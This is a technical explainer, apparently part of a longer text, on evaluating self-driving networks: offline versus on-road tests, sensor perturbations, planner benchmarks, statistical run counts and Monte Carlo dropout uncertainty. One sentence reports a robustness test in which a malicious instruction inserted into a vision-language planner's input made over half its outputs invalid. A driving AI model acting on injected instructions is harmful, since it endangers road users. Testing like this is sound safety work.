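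Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second, and its policy sends 10 commands a second. A steering error of 1 degree changes the heading by φ = 0.00646 radians, or 0.37 degrees, per command. The car travels one metre between commands, so each φ of heading error moves it φ metres sideways per command.

If the error is 1 degree every time and nothing corrects it, the heading error is φ after the first command, 2φ after the second and 20φ after two seconds. The sideways drift is

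$$\varphi\,(1+2+\dots+20) = 210\,\varphi \approx 1.36 \text{ metres}$$

Now let the errors be independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 degree. The first error affects all 20 steps and the last affects only one. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the drift is

$$\varphi\sqrt{1^2+2^2+\dots+20^2} = \varphi\sqrt{2870} \approx 0.35 \text{ metres}$$

Both policies have a mean squared steering error of one squared degree, though the random policy only matches this on average. The constant error takes the car out of a 3.5-metre lane within two seconds, while the random errors usually leave it well inside. The calculation updates the heading before each movement. Treating the motion as continuous instead gives 1.29 metres for the constant error and 0.33 metres for the random errors.

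Raising the rate to 30 commands a second makes the random errors cancel more completely, so the typical drift falls to about 0.2 metres. The drift from the constant error changes little, at 1.31 metres.

A recorded test can also make a policy look worse than it is, because a policy that is driving can respond to drift by steering back. Suppose it steers back by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off centre. A constant steering error of 1 degree then pushes the car only half a metre off centre, where the correction cancels the error. Whether a real network corrects itself like this depends on whether its training data included off-centre views and whether it can still detect the lane through the disturbance.

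Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested whether a network's steering error on recordings predicts how well it drives. They trained steering networks with different designs, training data and regularization, and let each one drive in CARLA. An evaluation consisted of 25 trips, each to a given destination among other traffic. They measured the share of trips completed, the share of the distance covered and the kilometres driven between infractions such as collisions or driving on the pavement. Steering error on recordings correlated only weakly with these measures. Two networks with the same error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could be catastrophically bad at driving.

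One of their alternative measures adds up the errors over a stretch of T steps before taking the absolute value, and weights each error by the speed v:

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\left|\,\sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t}-\hat{a}_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right|$$

Here a is the recorded angle, â is the network's angle, and V is the set of recorded frames. In the drift example, 20 constant errors add up to 20 degrees, while 20 independent errors add up to about 4.5 degrees. The ratio of these totals is about 4.5, close to the true drift ratio of 3.9. The measure needs frames in their original order, so a tester can't use it on shuffled frames or a random sample of them.

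Codevilla and colleagues also counted how often the network picked the wrong direction out of left, straight and right, and how often its error exceeded a fixed fraction of the recorded steering angle. They report that their measures correlated with driving quality more than 60% better than mean squared error did. Errors on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right also predicted driving quality better than errors on the front camera's images, presumably because a car that has gone off course sees similar views. The main experiments were in simulation, and the networks controlled only the steering, while an automated expert controlled the speed.

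### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same perturbations to recorded data and to a moving car. The car, a Volkswagen Passat plug-in hybrid, had five cameras, three lidars and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres. It drove at 20 kilometres per hour on a public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the right lane. The full route was 450 metres long, but most of the perturbation tests used only part of it.

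The tests covered two driving systems. One was a DAVE-2-style steering network trained on about 292,000 images from 150 drives on this street. The other, Autoware Mini, groups lidar points into objects and uses a map to plan a path around them.

The recorded test used one 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 lidar point clouds. On the road, software altered the live sensor data before it reached the driving system. Time limits on altering live data left 36 of the 41 camera perturbations and 20 of the 31 lidar perturbations usable. The team tested each perturbation at its highest severity first and went down a level only if the car failed. The road test had 119 runs, about one for each combination of perturbation and severity.

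The failures fall into five types. In an erratic start, the steering swings so much at first that the drive can't go ahead. Understeer means turning too little in a bend, and oversteer means turning too much. Out of road means leaving the lane on a straight, and a collision means hitting something stationary, such as a parked car.

| Camera perturbation | Mean squared steering error on recordings | Result on the road (level 5 is the strongest) |
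|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic start at levels 2 to 5 |
| False colour | 1.76 | Collision at levels 3 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Understeer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at level 5 |
| Histogram equalization | 0.65 | Completed at level 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteer at levels 3 to 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed at level 5 |
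| Pixelation | 0.10 | Oversteer at level 5, after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at level 5, after 96% of the route |

These errors are averages over the five severity levels, in squared radians at the steering wheel. An error of 0.10 is larger than it looks, because its square root is 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, which is common in passenger cars, this is about 1.2 degrees at the front wheels, slightly more than in the drift example. The effect on the car's path depends on whether the errors cancel, which the mean squared error doesn't measure.

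At least 15 of the 36 camera perturbations made the car fail at one or more levels. Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise did not cause failures even at full strength, which fits the earlier calculation that independent pixel noise is a weak test.

Snowflakes had the lowest average cross-track error of any camera perturbation, 0.35, even though they had the largest steering error on recordings and prevented the car from starting at four of the five levels. The average covers only completed runs, and the only completed run with snowflakes was at the mildest level. A tester can avoid this misleading comparison by reporting the number of completed runs next to the average, or by comparing perturbations over the same stretch of road.

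Completion rates can hide unsteady steering. Under histogram equalization, which spreads out the image's brightness values, the car finished at full severity but had the highest steering jitter of any camera perturbation, 13.1 compared with 2.7 for the steadiest.

For lidar, the recorded test measured retention, the share of objects found in the clean data that the system still finds in the disturbed data. Worst-case retention was about 65% both when points were removed at random and when some of the laser beams were removed, but the car completed the route in the first case and collided in the second. Uniform noise in the points' positions left retention above 90% but still caused a collision after 10% of the route. Of the 20 lidar perturbations, 16 caused at least one failure, mostly collisions.

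Retention is an average over frames, so it doesn't show whether missing detections are scattered or consecutive. During the real drives, parked vehicles disappeared from the system's list of objects and came back a few frames later. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this flicker stopped the planner from settling on a stable path. Even so, in the runs it completed, the system detected vehicles within five metres in at least 94% of cases.

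### How far the two rankings agree

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the recorded test with the road test by ranking the combinations of perturbation and severity on each. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the camera, the correlation between mean squared steering error and failure rate on the road was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. Using the largest steering deviation instead gave 0.55. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40, with a much wider interval of 0.16 to 0.61.

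The five worst camera combinations on recordings had no overlap with the five worst on the road, but this is weak evidence against recorded tests. With about one run per combination, a failure rate is almost always 0 or 1, and more than 30 camera combinations failed. Picking five from so many ties is largely arbitrary, so the correlation of 0.56 is the better guide. It suggests that a recorded test can help decide what to try first on the road, but not what to leave out.

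The order of the road tests leaves another gap. The recorded error for zigzag patterns and lightning peaked at an intermediate level, but the team never drove at that level because the car completed the route at the highest one.

The original steering network and the one retrained on perturbed images were also compared on the full route under real conditions. Each network made three runs per condition.

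| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Retrained network: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windshield | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network had completed its route with synthetic raindrops at full severity, but with real raindrops it failed 35% to 61% of the way through. The comparison isn't exact, because the real-rain route was longer and the synthetic result probably comes from a single run. It still suggests that passing a test with an artificial effect doesn't guarantee passing with the real one.

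Low steering jitter does not always mean good driving. In the mud tests, the original network steered more smoothly than the retrained one, with a jitter of 0.27 against 0.38, but failed in all three runs.

### Planners that output a path

For a planner, the counterpart of the steering error is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, usually called the L2 error. Liao and colleagues measured it over the next three seconds on 5,689 frames of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and also calculated a collision rate, the share of planned paths that would have hit something. UniAD and VAD are planners that use only cameras. OpenEMMA (here a version that Liao and colleagues built and trained themselves) and their own RoboDriveVLM use vision-language models, which take in images and text and write the planned path as text.

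| Planner | L2 error, clean | L2 error, motion blur | Collisions, clean | Collisions, motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 1.18 m | 0.13% | 1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.96 m | 0.22% | 0.62% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% | 0.54% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m | 0.40 m | 0.14% | 0.16% |

Motion blur raised UniAD's L2 error by a factor of 1.8 and its collision rate by a factor of nine. An extra half metre of error matters little on an empty road but can put the planned path through a parked car. RoboDriveVLM hardly changed under blur, but it also receives lidar and radar data. The L2 error of its camera-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.53 metres.

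Liao and colleagues summarize robustness as the collision rate under a disturbance divided by the rate on clean data. This ratio depends heavily on how well the planner drives on clean data. In fog, UniAD and OpenEMMA had nearly the same collision rate, 0.56% and 0.57%, but their ratios were 431% and about 100%. OpenEMMA looks unaffected because it was already colliding about that often in clear weather. Small clean rates also make the ratio unstable. UniAD's clean rate of 0.13% is only about seven of 5,689 frames.

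Vision-language models can also fail by writing something that isn't a path. The standard measures exclude these outputs, so Liao and colleagues multiply the ratio by one plus the share of invalid outputs. This penalty is too weak. When they inserted a malicious instruction into the text given to RoboDriveVLM, it returned 2,916 invalid outputs, just over half the total. On the remaining frames its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%, and the penalized score was 101%, almost the same as with no disturbance. Results tables should give the invalid share its own column, because a car that gets no path half the time is in serious trouble.

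These are all open-loop results, and the recorded cars do not react to the planned path.

NAVSIM, which Yeon and colleagues used for their tests with dirty lenses, moves a simulated car along the planned path for four seconds while the other road users follow their recorded movements. The second version adds synthetic views from positions off the recorded path, which tests whether the planner can recover. But as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out, it scores a single plan that the planner cannot revise. A fault that builds up over ten seconds will therefore not appear in the results.

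The NAVSIM score combines nine parts, including collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights, progress and comfort. Yeon and colleagues compared the GTRS-Dense planner with a version that can also look up older street-level photographs of the route ahead.

| Lens condition | GTRS-Dense | With street-level photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Mild mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
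| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud lowered the original planner's score by 23.9 points and the score of the version with photographs by 15.8. The photographs help because mud on the lens doesn't affect them, although they can't show a pedestrian who is there now. With frost, both versions lost about a fifth of their score, so the photographs gave little protection.

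The total score can rise even when one of its parts falls. On the clean synthetic views, adding the photographs raised the planner's progress score from 68.8 to 77.1 but lowered its collision-avoidance score from 91.2 to 89.5. A tester who cares mainly about safety should check the collision-avoidance score separately, both on clean images and under each disturbance.

Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with exactly one safety-critical scenario. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) argues that such short drives do not adequately test long-term planning. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) lists the benchmark's four measures as driving score, success rate, efficiency and comfort.

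Bench2Drive's default software can also do part of the steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that its controller, which turns the planner's path into steering commands, often ignores that path and steers straight for the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames. When they turned this behaviour off on a set of 10 routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A dummy policy that used no sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered for the route points scored 48.6.

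This is a particular problem for tests that disturb the sensors, because the dummy policy would get the same score under any amount of mud or noise. Before disturbing the sensors, a tester should check that the policy's own output steers the car and that the policy scores clearly higher than one without sensors.

### How many runs are needed

A run that ends safely may have been lucky. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, define a policy's safety as the probability that the car stays within a set of safe states for the whole of a fixed period. A tester estimates it by the share of runs in which that happens. For the estimate to be within θ of the true probability, with a chance of at most γ of being further off, it is enough to make

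$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

runs. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, θ and γ are both 0.05, and the formula gives ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, or 738 runs. The number does not depend on the policy, the simulator or the true safety, so a tester can fix it in advance and make the runs in parallel.

Because θ is squared, reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of runs from 738 to 18,445. Raising the confidence requires far fewer extra runs. To have all the estimates for 15 disturbances at five severities within 0.05 at once, with 95% confidence, a tester can divide γ by 75, which raises the number of runs for each combination from 738 to 1,602.

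If all 738 runs are safe, the formula allows a failure rate of up to 5%, but a direct calculation gives a much lower limit. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^738, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.4%. So 738 safe runs show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in fewer than about one run in 250. That is strong evidence of safety for a difficult roundabout, but not for an ordinary kilometre of road, where one failure in 250 would be terrible.

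The same calculation shows that a few runs establish little. The retrained network of Lambertenghi and colleagues completed all three runs with mud on the windshield, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. On the 10 routes that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used, the formula gives an error of 0.43 in the success rate, so UniAD's three successes out of 10 give only a rough estimate.

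A few runs can still be enough to show a large difference. Over the four adverse conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 of its runs and the original completed one of 12. Randomly shuffling these 24 results between the two networks would produce a split this favourable to the retrained one about once in 200,000 tries. There is therefore little doubt that the retraining helped on this street, although 12 runs are too few to estimate the retrained network's failure rate precisely.

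The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from one set of scenarios. If nothing varies between 738 simulations, they all give the same result and count as one run. Frames can't be counted as separate runs either, because the errors in neighbouring frames are closely related. At 10 frames a second, 738 frames cover a little over a minute of a single drive.

Michelmore and colleagues used the bound in an early CARLA experiment with a modified PilotNet, which received small greyscale images and chose from a list of steering angles. The car started about 10 metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing set boundaries. All the training data came from the simulator's autopilot in the clear noon weather setting, and the tests added other weather and lighting conditions.

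The researchers compared Monte Carlo dropout with two other ways of learning a distribution over the network's weights instead of one fixed set. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws many sets of weights by simulating physical motion, and variational inference fits a normal distribution over the weights. With all three methods, the car used the steering angle that the network predicted was most likely.

| Method | Estimated safety over all weathers (±0.05) |
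|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather. It did slightly better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in dim afternoon light but failed catastrophically in rain. Its overall score was 0.87 without the rainy runs and 0.58 with them, which is consistent with a third of the runs being in rain and nearly all of those failing. If only a tenth had been in rain, the same network would have scored about 0.78. An overall safety score depends on the mix of conditions as well as the policy, so a report should give a separate score for each condition.

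The experiment covers one manoeuvre and one small network, so it doesn't show that dropout is generally the least safe of the three methods. It measured how the car drove, but not whether the uncertainty rose when the driving went wrong. In another experiment in the same paper, high uncertainty made the car stop before an obstacle. Michelmore and colleagues expected retraining in all weathers to restore dropout's perfect score, and suggested using low scores like this one to decide where to collect more data.

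The statistical guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios from which the tester drew the runs. For this roundabout, it bounds the error from the limited number of runs, but not the error from differences between CARLA and a real road. If the team had tested only at clear noon, Monte Carlo dropout would have had a perfect score over 738 runs, with a valid guarantee, and the team would not have found that it failed in the rain.

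## Measuring uncertainty with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a steering network's uncertainty by running it many times on the same image, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and measuring how much the predictions vary. It requires no second network and no images labelled as uncertain. The amount of variation also depends on choices unrelated to the road, such as the dropout rate, so a tester has to interpret it carefully.

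### Running one image many times

The procedure has five steps:

1. Insert dropout layers into the network and choose a dropout rate for each.
2. Train the network with dropout on, as usual.
3. Leave dropout on after training.
4. Run the same image through the network T times, with a new random selection of units each time.
5. Take the mean of the T outputs as the steering angle and their variance as the uncertainty.

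If f_t(x) is the output of pass t for image x, the mean and variance are

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad s^2(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Suppose five passes give steering angles of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1 degrees. The mean is 2.1 degrees. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.20, so the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2 degrees. (Dividing by T − 1 instead of T, which corrects for the small sample, gives 0.22.) Now suppose mud on the lens changes the five outputs to -3, 6, 1, 4 and 2.5 degrees. The mean is still 2.1 degrees, so a tester who looked only at the mean steering angle would not notice any effect, but the standard deviation has risen to 3.0 degrees.

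Most software switches dropout off outside training, so it has to be turned on explicitly for step 3. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, set an option on each dropout layer that keeps it in training mode. Michelmore and colleagues put the whole network into training mode, which is riskier in general because some other layers, such as batch normalization, also behave differently in training. They processed 128 copies of each image as one batch.

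Papers also differ in what they call the dropout probability. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of keeping a unit, 0.9 in convolutional layers and 0.5 in fully connected ones, so the dropout rates are 0.1 and 0.5. Michelmore and colleagues define p as the share of units kept and give its value as 0.05. That would switch off 95% of the units, so they almost certainly mean a dropout rate of 0.05.

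### The Bayesian interpretation

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the usual justification for the method. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Training updates this distribution from the prior, held before seeing the data, to the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. On images unlike the training data, sets of weights that fit equally well can give very different outputs, and this variation is model uncertainty.

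Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with 250,000 weights. Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a simpler distribution q, which takes a trained weight matrix M and sets random columns to zero:

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1,\dots,z_K), \qquad z_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

Dropout does exactly this, so each pass uses one random draw from q. They show that ordinary training with dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) approximately minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions. The divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another.

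The result assumes that the network has dropout before every layer of weights, and that the dropout rate and weight decay match a prior and a noise level that suit the problem. It guarantees only that training searches for the best q of this form. Even the best q may be a poor approximation, since each column of weights can only be its trained value or zero.

Researchers often don't follow the first assumption in practice. Michelmore and colleagues left out dropout after the first layer, and Gal and Ghahramani, in a test on handwritten digits, used it only before the last fully connected layer. The spread of the outputs may still be useful, but its meaning no longer follows from the theory.

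The full formula of Gal and Ghahramani also adds a constant 1/τ to the variance to represent noise in the data. With a dropout rate p, a length scale l that says how quickly the function is expected to vary, N training examples and a weight decay λ,

$$\tau=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

Michelmore and colleagues used a τ of 0.00328, which adds 305 to every variance. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17.5, while the network's root mean squared error was 0.11, presumably in the same units. The constant is the same for every image, so it doesn't change which images have the highest uncertainty, but it makes the total useless as an estimate of the steering error. A tester who only wants the disagreement between passes can leave the constant out.

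Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and had them predict values well outside the training period. With dropout off, the network predicted a wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout on and repeated passes, the mean was still wrong, but the standard deviation was much larger than on the training data. The uncertainty also depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. It kept growing with distance from the data for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, but stayed bounded for the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs. The steering networks of Michelmore and colleagues use ReLU.

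### Scores for a network that chooses from a list

A classifier produces a probability for every steering bin, so its passes can differ in more than one way. Let p_t(c) be the probability of bin c in pass t, and let p̄(c) be its average over all passes. Michelmore and colleagues calculate three scores.

The variation ratio is the share of the T passes whose most probable bin differs from the most common result. If f passes give the most common result, the ratio is 1 − f/T.

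Predictive entropy measures how widely the average probabilities are spread:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c \bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c)$$

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate passes:

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of both entropy and mutual information is the nat. Two small cases with two bins show how they differ:

| Probabilities in the two passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of each pass | Mutual information |
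|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so predictive entropy is the same. In the first case, each pass gives one bin a fairly high probability, but the passes favor different bins, which suggests model uncertainty. In the second, every pass gives the two bins equal probability, which suggests data uncertainty. The variation ratio is 0.5 in the first case. In the second, it depends on how the software breaks ties, and is zero if the software always picks the first bin.

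None of these scores accounts for the distance between bins. Suppose one pass gives all its probability to a steering angle of 3.00 degrees and another gives all of it to 3.25. The mutual information is 0.693 nats, the same as for 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. This matters for the classifier of Michelmore and colleagues, which picked the correct bin only 67% of the time but was often just a few bins off. A tester can add a fourth score by calculating the average angle in each pass and taking the variance of those averages.

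Mutual information estimated from T passes also has an upper limit of ln T, which is 1.61 nats for five passes and 4.85 for 128. Estimates from few passes are also too low on average, for the same reason that dividing by T underestimates the variance. An alarm threshold set with 128 passes will therefore be too high for a system that runs only five.

### When left and right are both acceptable

Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle straight ahead by steering 8 degrees to either side. If five dropout passes predict -8 degrees and five predict +8, the mean is zero, and a car that steers by the mean will hit the obstacle. The standard deviation is 8 degrees, so a monitor that tracks it would still detect the disagreement.

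A regression network can also fail here without any warning. If the recorded drivers split evenly between left and right, the network learns the average, as it does at a fork in the road. Every pass gives an angle near zero, so the standard deviation is small. More recordings of the same kind would not help, because the network has already learned the average correctly. Dropout alone does not measure this disagreement in the data. The second output that Kendall and Gal use for data uncertainty should be large, since the recorded angles are about 8 degrees from the prediction.

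A classifier has less trouble because it can split its probability between the two bins. If every pass splits it the same way, the mutual information is zero and the entropy is high. The car then takes the most commonly chosen bin, and either one gets it past the obstacle.

Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution of outputs to have several peaks and warn that the mean and variance "only give a glimpse" of it. With 128 passes, a tester can plot the outputs and look for two groups. Amini and colleagues planned to replace their network's single steering output with a mixture of several normal distributions, each of which could represent one option. Averaging causes the same problem for planners, because the average of a path left of a parked car and a path right of it may go through the car.

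### Where the variance comes from

For a single linear layer, a short calculation gives the dropout variance exactly. The layer multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Dropout multiplies each input by z_i/(1 − p), where z_i is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

$$f=\sum_i w_i x_i\,\frac{z_i}{1-p}$$

The mean of z_i is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p). After division by 1 − p, the mean is 1 and the variance is p/(1 − p). The units drop out independently, so the variances of the terms add up:

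$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$$

Say three inputs contribute 3, -2 and 1.1 degrees to a steering angle of 2.1 degrees. Their squares add up to 14.21. With a dropout rate of 0.05, the variance is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.86 degrees. If 100 inputs contribute 0.021 degrees each, the steering angle is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.05 degrees. The formula doesn't use the training data directly. The standard deviation is large when the output depends on a few large contributions, so it only helps identify unfamiliar images if training produces weights that make this happen mainly on those images.

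In the formula, the variance also depends on the dropout rate, which someone has to choose. Raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.2 without changing the weights makes the standard deviation 2.2 times as large, although what the network has learned stays the same. Retraining at the new rate can undo much of this increase. Gal and Ghahramani trained hyperbolic-tangent networks on the carbon dioxide data with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and the uncertainties were almost the same once training had converged. Steering networks may not adjust as fully, so standard deviations from different networks are not necessarily comparable.

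The standard deviation also doesn't show how large the error is likely to be. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) predicted where vehicles on German motorways would be over the next five seconds. They combined dropout with an estimate of data uncertainty to draw regions that should have contained the true position 95% of the time, but did so 67% of the time. A correction fitted to 685 separate scenarios raised this to 96%. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests using separate calibration data to adjust the dropout rate after training until the spread matches the errors. The method uses a variant of dropout that multiplies units by random Gaussian numbers instead of switching them off.

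A darker image can produce a lower uncertainty even though it contains less information, which is worrying for tests in poor light. Halving every input to the linear layer halves every contribution, and so halves the standard deviation. The same holds for a ReLU network of any depth if it has no constant terms, because halving its input halves the output of every pass.

Real steering networks have constant terms, and their first layer rescales the pixels. This rescaling often maps black to -1 and white to +1, so black and white pixels have the same magnitude and mid-grey is zero. Darkening the image can then raise or lower the variance. If darkness or mud stops a ReLU unit from responding to the lane line, the unit outputs zero in nearly every pass and contributes almost nothing to the variance.

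Testers therefore have to measure the effect in a deep network. They can darken the same few hundred frames to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their brightness, add the noise a real dark image would have, and record the steering error and the standard deviation. If the error rises while the standard deviation falls, the monitor will fail to flag the larger errors at dusk.

Amini and colleagues trained a steering network on more than seven hours of driving in a Toyota Prius and found that the variance increased in tighter bends. Tight bends were also rarer in their data, so they took this as support for the idea that uncertainty rises where data are scarce. The formula gives a second explanation, because a larger steering output usually needs larger contributions, and these raise the variance however many bends the training data contain. Training a second network on equal numbers of bends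 and straights would help separate the two explanations.

### Osband's objection and learned dropout rates

Model uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected in 2016 that the variance from dropout at a fixed rate may not shrink, so it can represent something other than model uncertainty.

The smallest possible network is enough to show the problem. It has one weight w and a constant input of 1, and it trains on N examples that all have the same steering angle y. Averaged over the random selections, the squared error on each example is

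$$(w-y)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\,w^2$$

The first part is the error of the average output, and the second is the dropout variance. The sum is smallest at w = (1 − p)y. The network then outputs y when its unit is on and zero when it is off, with a standard deviation of

$$y\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For a steering angle of 2.1 degrees and a dropout rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.46 degrees. It does not depend on N, so it is the same after ten training examples as after ten million. If 100 identical units share the task, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05 degrees, again without any new data.

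Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed dropout rate causes this difficulty. With the rate p fixed, a network can reduce its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it can remove the uncertainty completely only if the weights are all zero, in which case it can't fit the data. They propose learning the rate during training along with the weights, so that it can fall as the amount of data grows.

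They add a term to the training loss for each layer. With K units in the layer, N training examples and a prior length scale l, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,\mathcal H(p)\right], \qquad \mathcal H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The function H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this part of the loss pushes the dropout rate towards one half. The ordinary prediction error pushes it towards zero, because randomly dropping units makes the output less accurate. Dividing the H(p) term by N weakens its effect as the dataset grows, while the factor K strengthens it in wide layers.

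Training adjusts p by following the slope of the loss, but a unit that is either on or off gives no slope to follow. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the on-off choice with a number between 0 and 1 that is nearly always close to one end:

$$\tilde z=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant called the temperature. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means the unit drops out. For instance, with p = 0.2 and t = 0.1, u = 0.5 gives about 0.000001, so the unit stays on, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, so it drops out. This smooth approximation is called the Concrete distribution.

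The method was tested on networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with added random noise of standard deviation 1. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Model uncertainty also fell, and the network's estimate of the noise approached the correct value of 1.

This partly answers the objection, because the uncertainty does shrink with data. But a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 is still high for a network trained on 10,000 points on a straight line. Each layer also uses a single rate for all images. A network trained on ten million highway images and no dirt tracks will learn low rates from the highways and apply them to dirt tracks too. Whether the spread is larger on dirt tracks than on highways still depends on how the units respond.

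Learning the dropout rates makes their choice less arbitrary. *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) put Concrete dropout after every convolutional layer and drew the starting rates at random between 0 and 0.5. It reports that the learned rates converge to the same values wherever they start. The alternative is to train a new network for every combination of rates, and five candidate rates in each of eight layers give 390,625 combinations.

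### Single units, feature maps and layers

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of units called a feature map. Neighbouring units in a map often respond to the same thing, so switching off one removes little information. Amini and colleagues compared ordinary dropout with spatial dropout, which switches off whole feature maps.

When k units drop out together, their contributions in the formula for the linear layer are added before squaring. If the contributions are all equal, the variance is k times as large as under ordinary dropout with the same weights. Each map in PilotNet's last convolutional layer has 18 units, so the standard deviation would be √18, or about 4.2, times as large. If units on the left of the map push the steering one way and units on the right push it the other way, their contributions partly cancel, and the variance can be smaller than under ordinary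 dropout. A threshold set for one kind of dropout therefore doesn't work for the other.

Training on the Prius data converged faster with spatial dropout than with ordinary dropout. Amini and colleagues also divided the steering error by the variance, which gives a high score to a network with large errors and low uncertainty. Spatial dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67. This is weak evidence that spatial dropout gives better uncertainty estimates, because doubling every variance would halve the score without helping to identify frames where the network steers badly.

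The position of the dropout layers also affects which uncertainty the spread measures. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result in every pass. If dropout is only in the fully connected layers and mud causes the convolutional layers to miss the lane line, all the passes start from the same wrong features. They may still produce different outputs, but the spread doesn't include any uncertainty about the features themselves.

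Late dropout takes much less computation, however, because the software can run the early layers once and repeat only the rest. PilotNet needs about 27 million multiplications per image, and less than half a percent of these are in the fully connected layers. With dropout only in those layers, 128 passes take about 1.6 times as much computation as one pass, compared with 128 times for dropout throughout the network. A tester could run both versions on the same disturbed frames to see how much late dropout misses.

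In a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, dropout can select units once for the whole sequence or again at every step. Chugh and Dorn use one selection for the whole sequence in their predictor's recurrent layers. In a planner, each pass would then produce the path of one consistent network. With a new selection at every step, the deviations would average out along the path, as independent steering errors do, and the spread across passes would be too small.

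### How many passes, and what they cost

The standard deviation from a few passes is itself a rough estimate. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, its typical relative error is about

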